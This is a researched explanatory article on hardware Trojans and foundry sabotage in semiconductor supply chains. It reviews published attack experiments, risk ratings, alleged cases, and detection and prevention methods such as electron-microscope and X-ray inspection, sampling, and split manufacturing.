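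The Trojans worked in all 25 of the researchers' chips. In the fastest AES circuit, the software had to scatter the Trojan's cells because there was little free space nearby. The steps in current were about 60 microamps instead of the planned 200, but the researchers could still tell them apart.

The laboratory conditions made the attack easier. The researchers switched on one encryption circuit at a time and cut the power to the other three. They had set the key themselves, and the procedure they describe read only the first eight of its 80 or 128 bits. Nothing suggests that the remaining bits would behave differently, but a busy chip with many circuits running would produce a much noisier signal.

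Perez and Pagliarini also estimate that laying out the whole chip again from the extracted netlist would have taken six or seven hours. Trippel and colleagues had excluded that kind of attack because they assumed an attacker wouldn't have enough time. For small chips, time may be less of an obstacle than they assumed, although an attacker without the designer's original constraints might produce a slower chip.

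### From 65 nm to the leading edge

Neither experiment used a leading-edge process or a large chip. Yang and colleagues report that their processor has roughly 100,000 gates, while the largest AI processors have hundreds of billions of transistors. Perez and Pagliarini expect that inserting a Trojan would take about as long on a larger chip, because the change is local. However, analysing the larger chip's speed and power could become overwhelming, and the attacker might have to settle for rougher estimates and a less reliable or more visible Trojan.

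Newer nodes also have stricter layout rules. Trippel and colleagues say that these increasingly complex rules make it costly to rearrange a finished layout. Pagliarini adds that the lowest layers of an advanced chip must follow a regular grid. These constraints would probably be a bigger problem for A2, which needs a specially drawn analogue cell, than for Perez and Pagliarini's Trojans, which use only standard cells from the foundry's library.

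The better insulators used in processes after 65 nm may help the attacker. Yang and colleagues found 65 nm awkward for A2 because its thin insulating layers let charge leak out of the capacitor. The researchers also expect A2 to be easier to hide in a complex PC processor, which has more suitable wires, but harder to trigger reliably because such processors have several copies of the same unit.

The experiments also provide little evidence about a foundry's own security, because in both cases the researchers added the Trojans themselves before having the chip made. No employee had to open a customer's file without permission, replace it with an altered version, or get that version through the foundry's checks and into the masks. Showing that the circuit works therefore doesn't establish whether anyone has ever done this at an operating foundry.

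### Trojans that add nothing

An attacker who cannot find space for new circuitry might change the existing circuits instead. One method alters the doping, the impurities that determine how each part of a transistor conducts. This can fix an input permanently at 0 or 1 without adding a gate or a wire. Yang and colleagues explain that because the attacker has only the existing circuit to work with, a good trigger is hard to build and ordinary tests are more likely to expose the fault.

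Swapping one standard cell for another looks more promising for an attacker. Dorschel and colleagues examined images of chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. At every node, they found pairs of cells with different functions that looked the same, or nearly the same, from the back of the chip. Most of these pairs had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The researchers used such swaps to design a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Like A2, the backdoor gives an ordinary program extra privileges. This appears to be the kind of stealthy, controllable substitution that Trippel and colleagues had not come across in 2019.

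The 28 nm library had markedly more look-alike cells than the older ones. That is a bad sign for newer nodes, but four libraries are too few to establish a trend, and 28 nm is far from the leading edge.

A foundry could also act before the layout exists. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) considers a foundry or library vendor that hides a Trojan inside the standard cells it gives to designers. The cells still perform their normal functions and the designer's netlist looks normal, so the designer places the Trojan in the chip without knowing it. This breaks the usual assumption that everything before fabrication is trustworthy, and the foundry doesn't have to rush to alter a finished layout. But it would have to prepare the cells before knowing how each customer would use them.

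### When the foundry has help

The A2 researchers had inside knowledge of the design, and a real foundry could get the same knowledge from an accomplice at the design company. A paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), rates how dangerous such collusion would be. It considers three parties that could insert a Trojan: the designer, the manufacturer, and the integrator, who combines the company's own circuit blocks with ones from outside suppliers.

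| Who works together to insert a Trojan | Severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Designer, integrator and manufacturer | 10 |
| Designer and integrator | 8 |
| Designer and manufacturer | Below 8 |
| Integrator and manufacturer | 6 |

Losing the designer weakens the group of attackers more than losing the manufacturer. Rekhi and colleagues reason that a designer knows the chip well enough to choose a very rare trigger, while a manufacturer has to add hardware to the layout, which makes the Trojan easier to find. They also assume that a larger group would insert more Trojans, making it more likely that at least one escapes notice.

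The scores are judgements and show only order, so an 8 is worse than a 6 by an unspecified amount. The reasoning about manufacturers fits A2 better than it fits cell swaps, which add no hardware. If swaps prove practical at newer nodes, the manufacturer's rating should probably go up.

Testers have no score in this example because they cannot insert a Trojan, but Rekhi and colleagues call testing a security-critical stage. A corrupt tester could pass chips without checking them, and the customer would lose one of its main chances to catch an attack. At the leading edge, this may not require companies to collude. If a customer buys TSMC's full service and does no tests of its own, TSMC is checking its own work, and the customer lacks the trusted tester that the standard threat model assumes.

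Tool vendors have no separate rating either. The NIST paper counts outside software as part of the design stage, and a vendor whose program converts the code or draws the layout could know much of what the designer knows. The NSA's catalogue of threats to ASICs, released in August 2026, includes design software among its 18 categories, along with design requirements, IT systems and circuit blocks from outside suppliers, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

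The manufacturer matters more for theft. Rekhi and colleagues' second example is a design protected by logic locking, which adds gates that keep the chip from working properly without a secret key. The designer and whoever loads the key into the chip already know the secret, so the ratings cover everyone else. The manufacturer is a strong adversary even when acting alone, because a foundry that makes chips for many companies may recognise parts of a new design. The danger grows if the manufacturer works with someone who has an unlocked chip, which could be any customer. The rating reaches 10 when the integrator, manufacturer, tester and user all cooperate.

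## How likely is sabotage at the foundry?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of a foundry hiding a Trojan in a customer's chip. Some time after the CHIPS Act passed in 2022, John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that in public there "really are no documented cases" of anyone maliciously planting a usable back door in hardware. He called this "the party line", since hardware companies talk about such things much less than software companies do. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (January 2026) still cited research, not incidents, to show that such Trojans are possible. A case could have surfaced later that year.

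### The cases people cite

The best-known allegation dates from October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had planted back doors in Supermicro server boards, whose users reportedly included the Department of Defense. Bloomberg's sources said someone had added a tiny chip at the board factory. All the customers named strongly denied the story. According to New Electronics' *Trust no-one*, it is still unclear whether the chip did what the sources claimed, and security agencies on both sides of the Atlantic said they could find no evidence of the tampering. Even if the story were true, the sabotage would have happened during board assembly rather than at the foundries that made the boards' processors.

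The 2012 case involved a real chip that anyone could examine, the ProASIC3, an FPGA from the American company Actel. Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs found an undocumented access route in the chip and recovered a secret key that opened it. They argued that an attacker with the key could get past the protection on a customer's configuration. Some early press coverage blamed China, though the researchers had not. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, replied that it had designed no feature for bypassing customers' security. It said the route led to an internal test facility, which it disabled in the chips it shipped. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the feature was, but neither attributed it to a foundry.

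Newer discoveries also point to designers rather than foundries. In 2023 the security company Kaspersky reported that attackers had broken into iPhones using undocumented hardware features in Apple's processors. Its researchers guessed that the features were for debugging or testing. In 2024 Philippe Teuwen of Quarkslab, a French security company, found a secret key that worked on every contactless card with a particular chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. That is much closer to a deliberate back door, but Fudan designed the chip.

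The evidence that states tamper with hardware after it leaves the factory is firmer. The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) describes how, in the early 1980s, the Soviet Union intercepted typewriters on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and altered them to obtain a copy of every document the staff typed. This required access to a few machines in transit but no help from a manufacturer.

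| Case | Where the change or feature came from | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Embassy typewriters, early 1980s | Interception during delivery | A US government board reported it as fact |
| Actel FPGA, 2012 | The chip's designer | The access route existed; its purpose and danger are disputed |
| Supermicro boards, 2018 | Board assembly, by Bloomberg's account | Disputed |
| Apple processors, 2023 | Probably the chip's designer | Attackers used the features; their purpose is unknown |
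| Fudan card chip, 2024 | The chip's designer | The secret key works; the motive is unknown |

People also confuse other problems with sabotage. Counterfeiters relabel old parts from discarded equipment and sell them as new. The parts may fail early, but the seller's motive is money. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities, came from techniques that engineers had considered good practice for speeding up processors. Changes to a chip's firmware (the low-level software that runs on it) are most likely during programming or repair, when legitimate updates can hide them.

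The Department of Defense lists poor quality control, reliability failures, counterfeits and malicious insertion as separate risks, according to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016). They can be hard to tell apart in a failed part, because a chip sabotaged to wear out early can look like one with an ordinary defect.

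### Where the "most significant weakness" claim comes from

In 2019, Trippel and colleagues claimed that the US government had called the untrusted foundry the supply chain's most significant weakness. In support, they cite only the Defense Science Board's report of February 2005, which doesn't support the claim very well and carries a notice that its opinions are not necessarily the Defense Department's official position.

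The board also doesn't appear to have ranked the foundry first. It wrote that design data and the data for making masks offered the "best opportunities" for adding subversive circuitry, and that fabrication after those stages was less attractive to an attacker. The claim that it did rank the foundry first is stronger if mask-making counts as part of the foundry's work, as it does at TSMC.

The Defense Science Board called adversaries' opportunities to manipulate US chips "enormous and increasing" as production moved abroad, and it wanted trusted foundries to make all the custom chips in mission-critical systems. But hidden circuits were only one of the dangers behind this advice. The board was also concerned about the theft of designs and changes to the manufacturing process that would shorten a chip's life.

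### How the Air Force panel ranked the stages

In 2023 Coleman's panel rated how likely a malicious change would be at each stage of a custom chip's life and how serious the consequences would be. The table shows the panel's ratings for integrity, from design to configuration.

| Stage | Likelihood | Consequence | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | High | High | High |
| Verification of the design | Medium | High | Medium to high |
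| Mask-making | Low | High | Medium to low |
| Wafer fabrication | Low | High | Medium to low |
| Packaging | High | High | High |
| Testing of finished chips | High | High | High |
| Configuration and programming | High | High | High |

The panel thought it would be extremely difficult to alter a chip or the manufacturing process without detection. Leading-edge fabs are highly automated, and their owners check constantly for small variations because these ruin chips. The panel said an attacker "would find almost everything else a softer target".

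People who study hardware attacks tend to agree that sabotage is more likely during design than at the foundry. Matthew Hicks, who helped create the A2 Trojan, told Semiconductor Engineering that it is much easier to insert a Trojan into design code or a purchased circuit block than at a foundry. He expects attackers to target design first and foundries later, as each layer becomes better protected. John Villasenor (2013), in *Compromised By Design?*, also concluded that manufacturing was "not the weak link". He reasoned that a manufacturer receives only shapes and locations, and that working out a whole chip from these is slow and expensive. This argument is weaker now because Perez and Pagliarini's attacker needed to recognise only one encryption circuit.

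The panel's ranking covers only digital custom chips more advanced than 12 nm, which leaves out most military chips. The panel recommended extending the analysis to older and analogue chips. The ratings are the panel's consensus opinion rather than a count of incidents. Some members worked for companies with a stake in the answer, including Intel, which wants more foundry business. Others came from Sandia and the NSA, including the NSA's chief of hardware reverse engineering.

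The panel rated two steps in the fab as low-risk, not the foundry as a whole company. A customer who buys TSMC's full service also has TSMC package and test its chips, and the panel rated both of those steps high-risk.

### Why would a foundry do it?

Hicks says he "got laughed out of the room" when he first showed his work to chip manufacturers, who asked why anyone would do such a thing.

A foundry is unlikely to gain enough commercially from a Trojan to justify the risk of exposure. If exposure cost TSMC a single year's revenue, $122 billion in 2025, even a 1 per cent chance of exposure would mean an expected loss of $1.2 billion.

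Attackers can also do the same damage more cheaply in other ways. New Electronics points out that software attacks have worked so well for states and criminals that neither has much reason to pay to compromise hardware. The Defense Science Board likewise included the attacker's alternatives, such as altering software, among the factors that determine the risk.

But the threat of commercial ruin might not deter a foreign intelligence service from recruiting a foundry engineer, since TSMC would bear the losses. The Defense Science Board also warned that commercial firms eager for business "may be subject to overriding national control in times of stress". In a war, a government might accept damage to its foundry's reputation to disable a single enemy weapon system.

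According to the board's report, prosecutors in Taiwan were reportedly investigating allegations in 2002 that a former TSMC manager had sold process secrets to a Chinese firm. Stealing files is much easier than altering a chip, though, because the thief doesn't have to get anything past the fab's checks.

Villasenor argues that if one in a thousand of the world's hundreds of thousands of chip designers would corrupt a design for money or some other reason, that is still hundreds of people with the right skills and access. His one-in-a-thousand rate is only illustrative. The same reasoning applies to foundries, but probably with smaller numbers, since fewer people there can both open a finished layout and change it.

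### What the lack of cases can prove

A successful Trojan stays hidden, so a clean public record is what one would expect if there had been no attacks, and also if there had been a few good ones. A simple formula shows how much the silence is worth. If there have been n attacks, and each independently had a chance d of becoming public by now, then:

chance of no public case = (1 − d)^n

If each attack had a 1 per cent chance of becoming public, ten attacks would all stay hidden 90 per cent of the time, and 100 attacks would all stay hidden 37 per cent of the time. With 300 attacks, the chance that none becomes public falls to about 5 per cent. If each attack had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, about 30 attacks would be enough to bring it that low. Nobody knows the true chance for each attack, which depends partly on how well buyers can inspect chips. The lack of public cases is therefore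 reasonable evidence against widespread sabotage, but poor evidence against a handful of attacks on valuable targets.

Governments might also keep a discovery secret. The Defense Science Board advised the United States to protect its detection methods, because an adversary who understood them could design attacks to avoid them. Cohen (2007) told a House hearing in March that studies by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, had found "plausible instances" in which threats to chip integrity were real. He said he couldn't describe the details in public. His testimony is suggestive, but it didn't confirm an attack, and his use of "tampering" included counterfeiting.

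Secret evidence could also suggest that sabotage is unlikely. Coleman's list of the panel's briefings includes a classified one on the NSA's view of the threat and another from Sandia on gaps in assurance for the most advanced chips. The panel still put mask-making and wafer fabrication at the bottom of its ranking. If the government had strong secret evidence of sabotage in leading-edge fabs, the panel would probably have ranked those steps higher.

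### One mask, many chips

Sabotage at the foundry could affect a very large number of chips. An altered mask used for 1,000 wafers of processors the size of those in phones would change more than half a million chips. By comparison, someone who intercepts equipment in transit, as the Soviets did, can alter only that equipment.

Altering so many chips gives people more chances to notice the change, and any sample a buyer took apart would contain it. The attacker also may not know where the chips will end up. The Defense Science Board thought that off-the-shelf parts carried less risk if suppliers didn't know which ones were going into weapons.

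A selective trigger could get around part of this problem. Villasenor describes malicious circuits that would activate on a set date, near particular GPS coordinates or on receiving an outside signal. Such a Trojan could be present in thousands of ordinary products and act in only a few. But it would need more circuitry than A2's trigger, or access to signals such as the date and location, which many chips don't have.

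A Trojan in military equipment can also stay useful for a long time. According to CyberScoop, the Defense Science Board's later study, *Cyber Supply Chain* (2017), warned that weapons already in service might contain back doors, that almost all of them had entered service without formal plans to guard against malicious parts, and that their configurations typically stay the same for very long periods. This describes the weapons' exposure and isn't evidence that anyone has attacked them.

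### Probability or consequences?

Few dispute that sabotage could have serious consequences. The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) warns that, in principle, "a handful of rogue transistors" could undermine a device with many chips. Coleman's panel gave the consequences of lost integrity its highest rating at every stage, including mask-making and wafer fabrication, so its ranking of the stages depends entirely on likelihood.

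The 2005 board, Villasenor, Hicks and the 2023 panel all considered design easier to attack than fabrication. The board also considered masks very risky, but the panel did not. The panel was judging newer technology, and 18 years of automation may explain some of the difference.

The absolute probability is much less certain. The panel reviewed the Pentagon's pilot programme for checking chips with manufacturing data and found that the programme had not quantified the likelihood or impact of the threats and was treating them all as equal. Without a rate of past attacks to work from, experts cannot settle whether foundry sabotage is negligible or merely rare.

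How much the chance of sabotage matters depends on what the chip is for. Suppose the chance is one in 10,000. Preventing sabotage would be worth about $10 for a $100,000 batch of office equipment, but $1 million for a $10 billion fleet of aircraft that all use the same chip. If the chance were a hundred times smaller, protecting the fleet would be worth only $10,000. A buyer with a lot to lose therefore has good reason to care about the probability, even though nobody can measure it, while most buyers can safely ignore it. Even the Pentagon has not treated the danger as overriding. The panel knew of no defence programme that had made chips to reduce risk regardless of cost.

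## Can a buyer tell whether a chip has been altered?

A buyer has a good chance of finding a large or careless change to a chip, but small changes are much harder to find. Nobody can yet check every part of a leading-edge chip, let alone do so for every chip in an order. To look for changes, a buyer can run the chip to see whether it gives the right answers, measure its power use, timing or emissions, or take pictures of the circuit inside.

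### Running tests

In functional testing, the buyer feeds inputs to the chip and compares its outputs with those the design should produce. The buyer needs a test machine and a description of the correct behaviour, but no second chip for comparison, and the test leaves the chip intact. Dorschel and colleagues consider it cheaper than physical inspection and cheap enough to use routinely.

Functional testing catches changes that affect normal operation. For example, if a foundry has fixed an input permanently at 0, the chip will probably give a wrong answer sooner or later. Testing misses a Trojan with a rare trigger unless a test happens to set it off.

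Trying every possible input would take far too long. A chip with 100 input bits has 2^100 inputs, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years, and a million such machines would need 40 million years.

Chips also store data, which can change the effect of an input. Each stored bit doubles the number of cases. With 1,000 stored bits, about enough for two lines of text, the total rises to around 10^331. The A2 Trojan exploits this dependence on history with a trigger that responds only to a rapid run of repeated events.

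Testers therefore try a tiny selection of cases. Suppose a trigger is activated by one particular pattern on 32 wires, and the tests make every pattern equally likely. At a billion tests a second, testers would hit the right pattern after about four seconds on average. With 64 wires, the average wait would be 585 years.

Tests designed with an attacker in mind can work better than random ones. The backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues designed for the Ibex processor has no trigger and gives every program full privileges. Well-behaved programs run normally, but the fault shows when a program tries to access something that should be off-limits. A buyer who checks that the chip blocks forbidden requests would have a good chance of noticing it. But no test of outputs would catch a Trojan that only leaks a key through the power supply.

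### Measuring power, timing and emissions

Added circuitry uses some power, slows signals on the wires it is attached to and changes the chip's electromagnetic emissions. In side-channel analysis, the buyer looks for these effects by comparing measurements of the chip with those of one known to be good, called a golden chip. The method doesn't damage the chips, so a buyer can test every chip in the order.

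Measuring a chip's power use and speed works best against large Trojans. Trippel and colleagues point out that this method can detect only differences larger than normal manufacturing variation. Transistors vary slightly in their dimensions and in the impurities in their silicon, so two unaltered chips from the same wafer can use different amounts of power and run at different speeds.

The A2 Trojan's trigger used at most half a microwatt in simulation, in a processor that used over 16,000. If the power use of unaltered chips had a standard deviation of 5 per cent (an assumed figure), they would typically differ from the average by about 800 microwatts, 1,600 times the trigger's maximum. Measuring the same chip repeatedly reduces instrument error but not the variation between chips.

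The buyer could average over many chips instead. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of chips, so the buyer would need about 2.6 million chips to reduce it from 800 microwatts to half a microwatt, and the Trojan's effect would still be no bigger than the uncertainty. Shutting down most of the processor would help more. If the part still running used only 100 microwatts, unaltered chips would typically differ by 5 microwatts, which is still ten times what the trigger uses.

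A Trojan that leaks data through the chip's power consumption has to produce a signal the attacker can read, and a buyer might be able to read it too. But the buyer would have to measure at the right moment and separate the signal from the rest of the chip's activity.

Side-channel analysis needs a golden chip, one known to be free of Trojans, for comparison. If the foundry altered a mask and used it for the whole order, every chip has the same Trojan and the order contains no golden chip. A buyer could measure a few chips, then take them apart and check them against the layout. If they were clean, their measurements would serve as the reference for the rest. Side-channel analysis would then depend on the slower and more expensive method of taking chips apart.

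### Four chips under an electron microscope

The traditional way to look inside a chip is to grind away its layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. Fully reverse-engineering chips to find Trojans is very expensive and can take months, according to *EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022).

A buyer who already has the layout can check the chip without first stripping the wiring layers. The standard cells are at the bottom of the chip, under the wiring, so an analyst can turn the chip over, remove the silicon from the back and photograph the cells.

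In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Moos had designed the chips for his doctoral research, so the team had both the finished silicon and the original layouts. They couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so a "red team" secretly changed the layouts. A "blue team" then looked for places where the chip and the altered layout differed.

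The red team made ten changes to each chip's layout, at random positions. In four places, it replaced a logic cell with filler, so that the real chip appeared to contain a cell added by the foundry. In the other six, it replaced a cell with a different one, so that the foundry appeared to have swapped it.

The blue team's software searched for added cells by looking for vias, small vertical connections between layers, in areas that should have contained only filler. It searched for swapped cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of the same cell type.

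| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Time to take the images | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
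| Time to run the software | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Debris or dust caused 161 of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* quotes Puschner as saying that the results give cause for "cautious optimism". It adds that dirt matters more on newer chips because, at 28 nm, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells.

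The times in the table don't include preparing the chips, which required milling, chemical etching and skilled staff. Steffen Becker, who led part of the research, told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that a better electron microscope might have caught the missed changes but would be a "multi-million dollar investment".

The experiment is good evidence that a buyer can find extra logic cells on a small chip. A2 also needs extra components, so a similar search might find it, though the team didn't test A2. The evidence on swapped cells is weaker because the red team chose its changes at random, while a real attacker would look for cells that are hard to tell apart.

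Pictures of the cells also don't show changes to the wiring higher up, and they wouldn't normally show an attack that altered only the doping of a transistor. Dorschel and colleagues note that special electron microscope techniques can make doping visible, but they expect good images of a whole chip's doping to be costly and difficult to get.

### Better software and identical cells

After the 2023 experiment, the Bochum researchers hoped that machine learning would find the three changes they had missed. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues found all three in the same images without machine learning. Their software reduces each cell to the positions of its vias and combines 50 examples of each cell type into a reference, so that dirt and noise in any one image matter less. It then checks whether another cell type fits the image better than the type named in the layout.

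This method found all 24 swapped cells. It cut the false alarms for swapped cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm, but they rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm they rose from six to more than 5,000 because the software misclassified bright spots in the images as vias. The researchers suggest using the old and new methods together because the two fail for different reasons.

The work is not very labour-intensive. For the 28 nm chip, the computing took about a day on a laptop, and manual review took another two to four hours.

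The method found all 24 swaps, but it would not find every possible swap. Dorschel and colleagues also tested it on the most similar cells in each library. At 28 nm, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns, and the method missed swaps between them at very high rates. The researchers' Ibex backdoor uses two such swaps at 28 nm.

Better software cannot recover a difference that the image does not contain. Stripping the chip from the front to see the lowest metal layer would separate some of the look-alikes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to show little or no difference between the closest pairs. (A designer can avoid using those cells, which is a way of protecting the design before it goes to the foundry.)

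Machine learning may be more useful for speeding up the work and for recognising cells in poor images. Al Hasan and colleagues propose training a neural network on real and synthetic microscope images. They also want designers to put a sample of every standard cell in the chip's empty space. The buyer could test those cells electrically and then train the network on images of them, so the training images would come from the chip being examined. Their goal was to scan a 4 × 4 mm chip made at 22 nm in less than a day. At the speed of the 28 nm experiment, scanning that area would take 25 days.

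More recently, researchers have tried to recognise cells without a trusted reference. In 2025 *Genetic Algorithm-Assisted Golden-Free Standard Cell Library Extraction from SEM Images* described a program that searches images of a chip for repeated patterns. For an encryption circuit, it found 100 per cent of the standard cells at 90 nm and 92.78 per cent at 32 nm. That would help someone studying an unknown chip, but it isn't enough for a buyer looking for Trojans, because an attacker has to change only a few cells and the program might miss them.

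### X-raying a chip without destroying it

X-rays can pass through a chip and show its wiring in three dimensions, while electron microscopes image only the surface. The leading group in this X-ray imaging, at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, uses a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays from fast-moving electrons.

The group's technique is called ptychography. A narrow X-ray beam hits the chip at many overlapping spots, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays from each. Because the spots overlap, a computer can work out which structure would have produced all the patterns. Repeating this from different angles gives a three-dimensional image.

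In 2017 the group reached a resolution of 14.6 nm. The imaging did no damage, but the researchers had to damage the chip beforehand by cutting out a pillar about 11 micrometres wide, according to Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution*. Levi and Aeppli, who both worked on the project, write in *The Naked Chip* (2022) that one of the chips was a 22 nm Intel processor the team had bought in a shop for about $50.

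The group then built a microscope that could examine a chip without cutting a piece out. The X-rays could penetrate only about 30 micrometres, too little to pass through a chip edge-on, so the machine tilts the chip to shorten their path and rotates it in the beam. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Scan*, used it on a chip made at 16 nm. Like the Bochum team, they put a false piece of wiring into the layout file, and their software found the mismatch automatically. They planted only one error in a small area, so the test shows that the comparison can work but does not measure a detection rate.

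By 2024 the group had improved the resolution to 4 nm. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) explains that the researchers replaced one long exposure with bursts of short ones, which let them measure and correct a slight wobble in the beam. Collecting the data for the image took 40 hours, which a synchrotron upgrade could in theory reduce to one.

Two instruments that don't need a synchrotron are also under development. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (2023), Levine, Alpert and colleagues imaged part of a circuit made at 130 nm without removing it from the larger chip. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) describes a laboratory instrument with a new detector that is meant to be much faster than its predecessor, which took about 240 hours to scan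 the same region. Foundries looking for the cause of a fault need results in about a day. Laboratory machines could provide that more conveniently than a synchrotron, but according to the paper, synchrotrons will probably always be faster and produce sharper images.

### How long would a whole chip take?

The table uses the published times to estimate how long one machine would need for a chip of one square centimetre, about the size of a phone or laptop processor. It assumes that the machine runs day and night and that the time grows in proportion to the area.

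| Method | Area scanned | Time taken | Time for 1 cm² at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, 28 nm chip (Puschner and colleagues) | 0.962 mm² | 36 hours | 5 months |
| X-rays, 500 nm resolution (Holler and colleagues) | 0.09 mm² | 30 hours | Nearly 4 years |
| X-rays, 19 nm resolution (Holler and colleagues) | 0.00126 mm² | 60 hours | About 545 years |

For a leading-edge chip, the electron microscope estimate is probably too low. Smaller cells need finer images, and halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels, so five months would become 20. A buyer with several identical chips to destroy could split the work among several microscopes. There would also be more false alarms. At the rate of the 2026 method on the 28 nm chip, one square centimetre would produce about 9,500 false alarms for swapped cells alone. An analyst who spent a minute on each would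 need four working weeks.

Levi and Aeppli wrote in 2022 that mapping all the wiring in even the most advanced processors was already possible and took "more than a day", but their own figures suggest it would take far longer. A scan at 500 nm resolution is also much too coarse to show the finest wires, which are tens of nanometres apart. They acknowledge that scanning a whole chip at the highest resolution would be impractical, and recommend zooming in on areas of interest. That works well for a known fault but less well for a Trojan, which could be anywhere on the chip.

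Brighter X-rays would shorten the scans. *SLS-2*, a description of the Swiss synchrotron's upgrade, reports an expected increase of about 40-fold in the X-rays that ptychography can use. If scan times fell by the same factor, the 545-year scan would take about 14 years. Holler and colleagues thought that a combination of improvements could eventually provide a 10,000-fold increase, which would cut the scan to about 20 days.

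But 19 nm is too coarse for some leading-edge features. Holler and colleagues expected the same 10,000-fold increase to improve the resolution only about tenfold for the same area and time. The exposure needed therefore rises with the fourth power of the resolution, so going from 19 to 4 nm would take about 500 times as much exposure. Better processing, like that of the 2024 group, could reduce that somewhat, but a complete scan at 4 nm would probably still take years with the brightest source they hoped for.

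The Swiss group (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) writes in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that high-resolution X-ray methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. The group plans to save time by using the regular, layered structure of chips. Another approach is to rotate the sample continuously during the scan instead of stopping at each angle. *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography* (2026) reports that this cuts a scan from about four hours to nearly an hour, and could cut it to 30 minutes. Even that potential eightfold speedup is small compared with what a whole chip requires.

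### Checking a sample

If a method destroys the chip, the buyer can use it only on a sample. When the foundry has altered every chip in the order, one thoroughly examined chip is enough. When it has altered only some, the sample may miss them all:

chance of missing every altered chip = (1 − f)^n

Here f is the share of chips that are altered and n is the number the buyer examines. The formula assumes that the buyer picks chips at random from a large batch and always recognises an altered one.

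Suppose a buyer orders 10,000 chips and 100 of them, or 1 per cent, have a Trojan. If the buyer destroys 20, the chance of missing every altered chip is 0.99^20, or 82 per cent. To reduce that to 5 per cent, the buyer would have to destroy about 300. If each chip takes 40 hours, as the small 28 nm chip did, one microscope would need 16 months. For one-square-centimetre chips, which take five months each, it would need well over a century.

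The buyer would have to destroy more chips, about 600, if the inspection recognised only half the altered chips it examined, as with the swapped cells at 28 nm in 2023.

A clean sample of 300 chips would make the buyer fairly confident that under 1 per cent of the batch of 10,000 was altered, but up to 100 chips could still have a Trojan. If an attacker had altered just one chip, for a particular weapon, the sample would have only a 3 per cent chance of including it.

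The likelihood that only some chips are altered depends on where the change is made. A small sample works well for detecting an altered mask, unless the foundry switches masks during the run. A mask can also carry several copies of a small chip, and an attacker could alter just one of them. If one of eight copies were altered, one chip in eight would be affected, and a random sample of 23 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. A buyer who knew where each chip came from on the wafer would need only eight, one from each position on the mask.

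Sampling is weakest against someone who swaps finished chips during packaging or delivery, because the attacker can choose to replace very few. Side-channel measurements may do better, because the buyer can measure every chip, and a substitute from a different design or production line might stand out, though a chip from the same line with only two extra cells probably would not.

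## Can a design be protected from the factory that makes it?

Before sending the layout to the foundry, a designer can hide part of the design or make it harder to alter. These measures work against particular attacks, but none cheaply protects a whole leading-edge chip, and most work only for custom chips.

### Splitting the chip between two fabs

A fab builds a chip from the bottom up, first the transistors and then the wiring above them. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and perhaps the lowest wires. It ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted fab, which adds the rest of the wiring. The upper wires are larger and easier to make, so the trusted fab can be older. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) explains that the first foundry sees a "sea of largely unconnected gates", while the second sees wiring but no gates.

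Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities proposed split manufacturing to DARPA around 2006, and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, later funded much of the work. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) describes a test in which Vaidyanathan and colleagues made 130 nm chips with GlobalFoundries' Singapore fab as the untrusted foundry and IBM's Vermont fab as the trusted one.

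One of the chips was a small memory. In tests of ten samples, the researchers found that the split version ran at the same clock speed as a conventional one. It took up 25 per cent less area and used 12 per cent less power, but only because they had redesigned the memory. The other chip converted digital signals to analogue ones, and any difference between its two versions was within measurement noise. Across the split chips that researchers have made, Perez and Pagliarini report almost no manufacturing faults and a performance loss of about 5 per cent.

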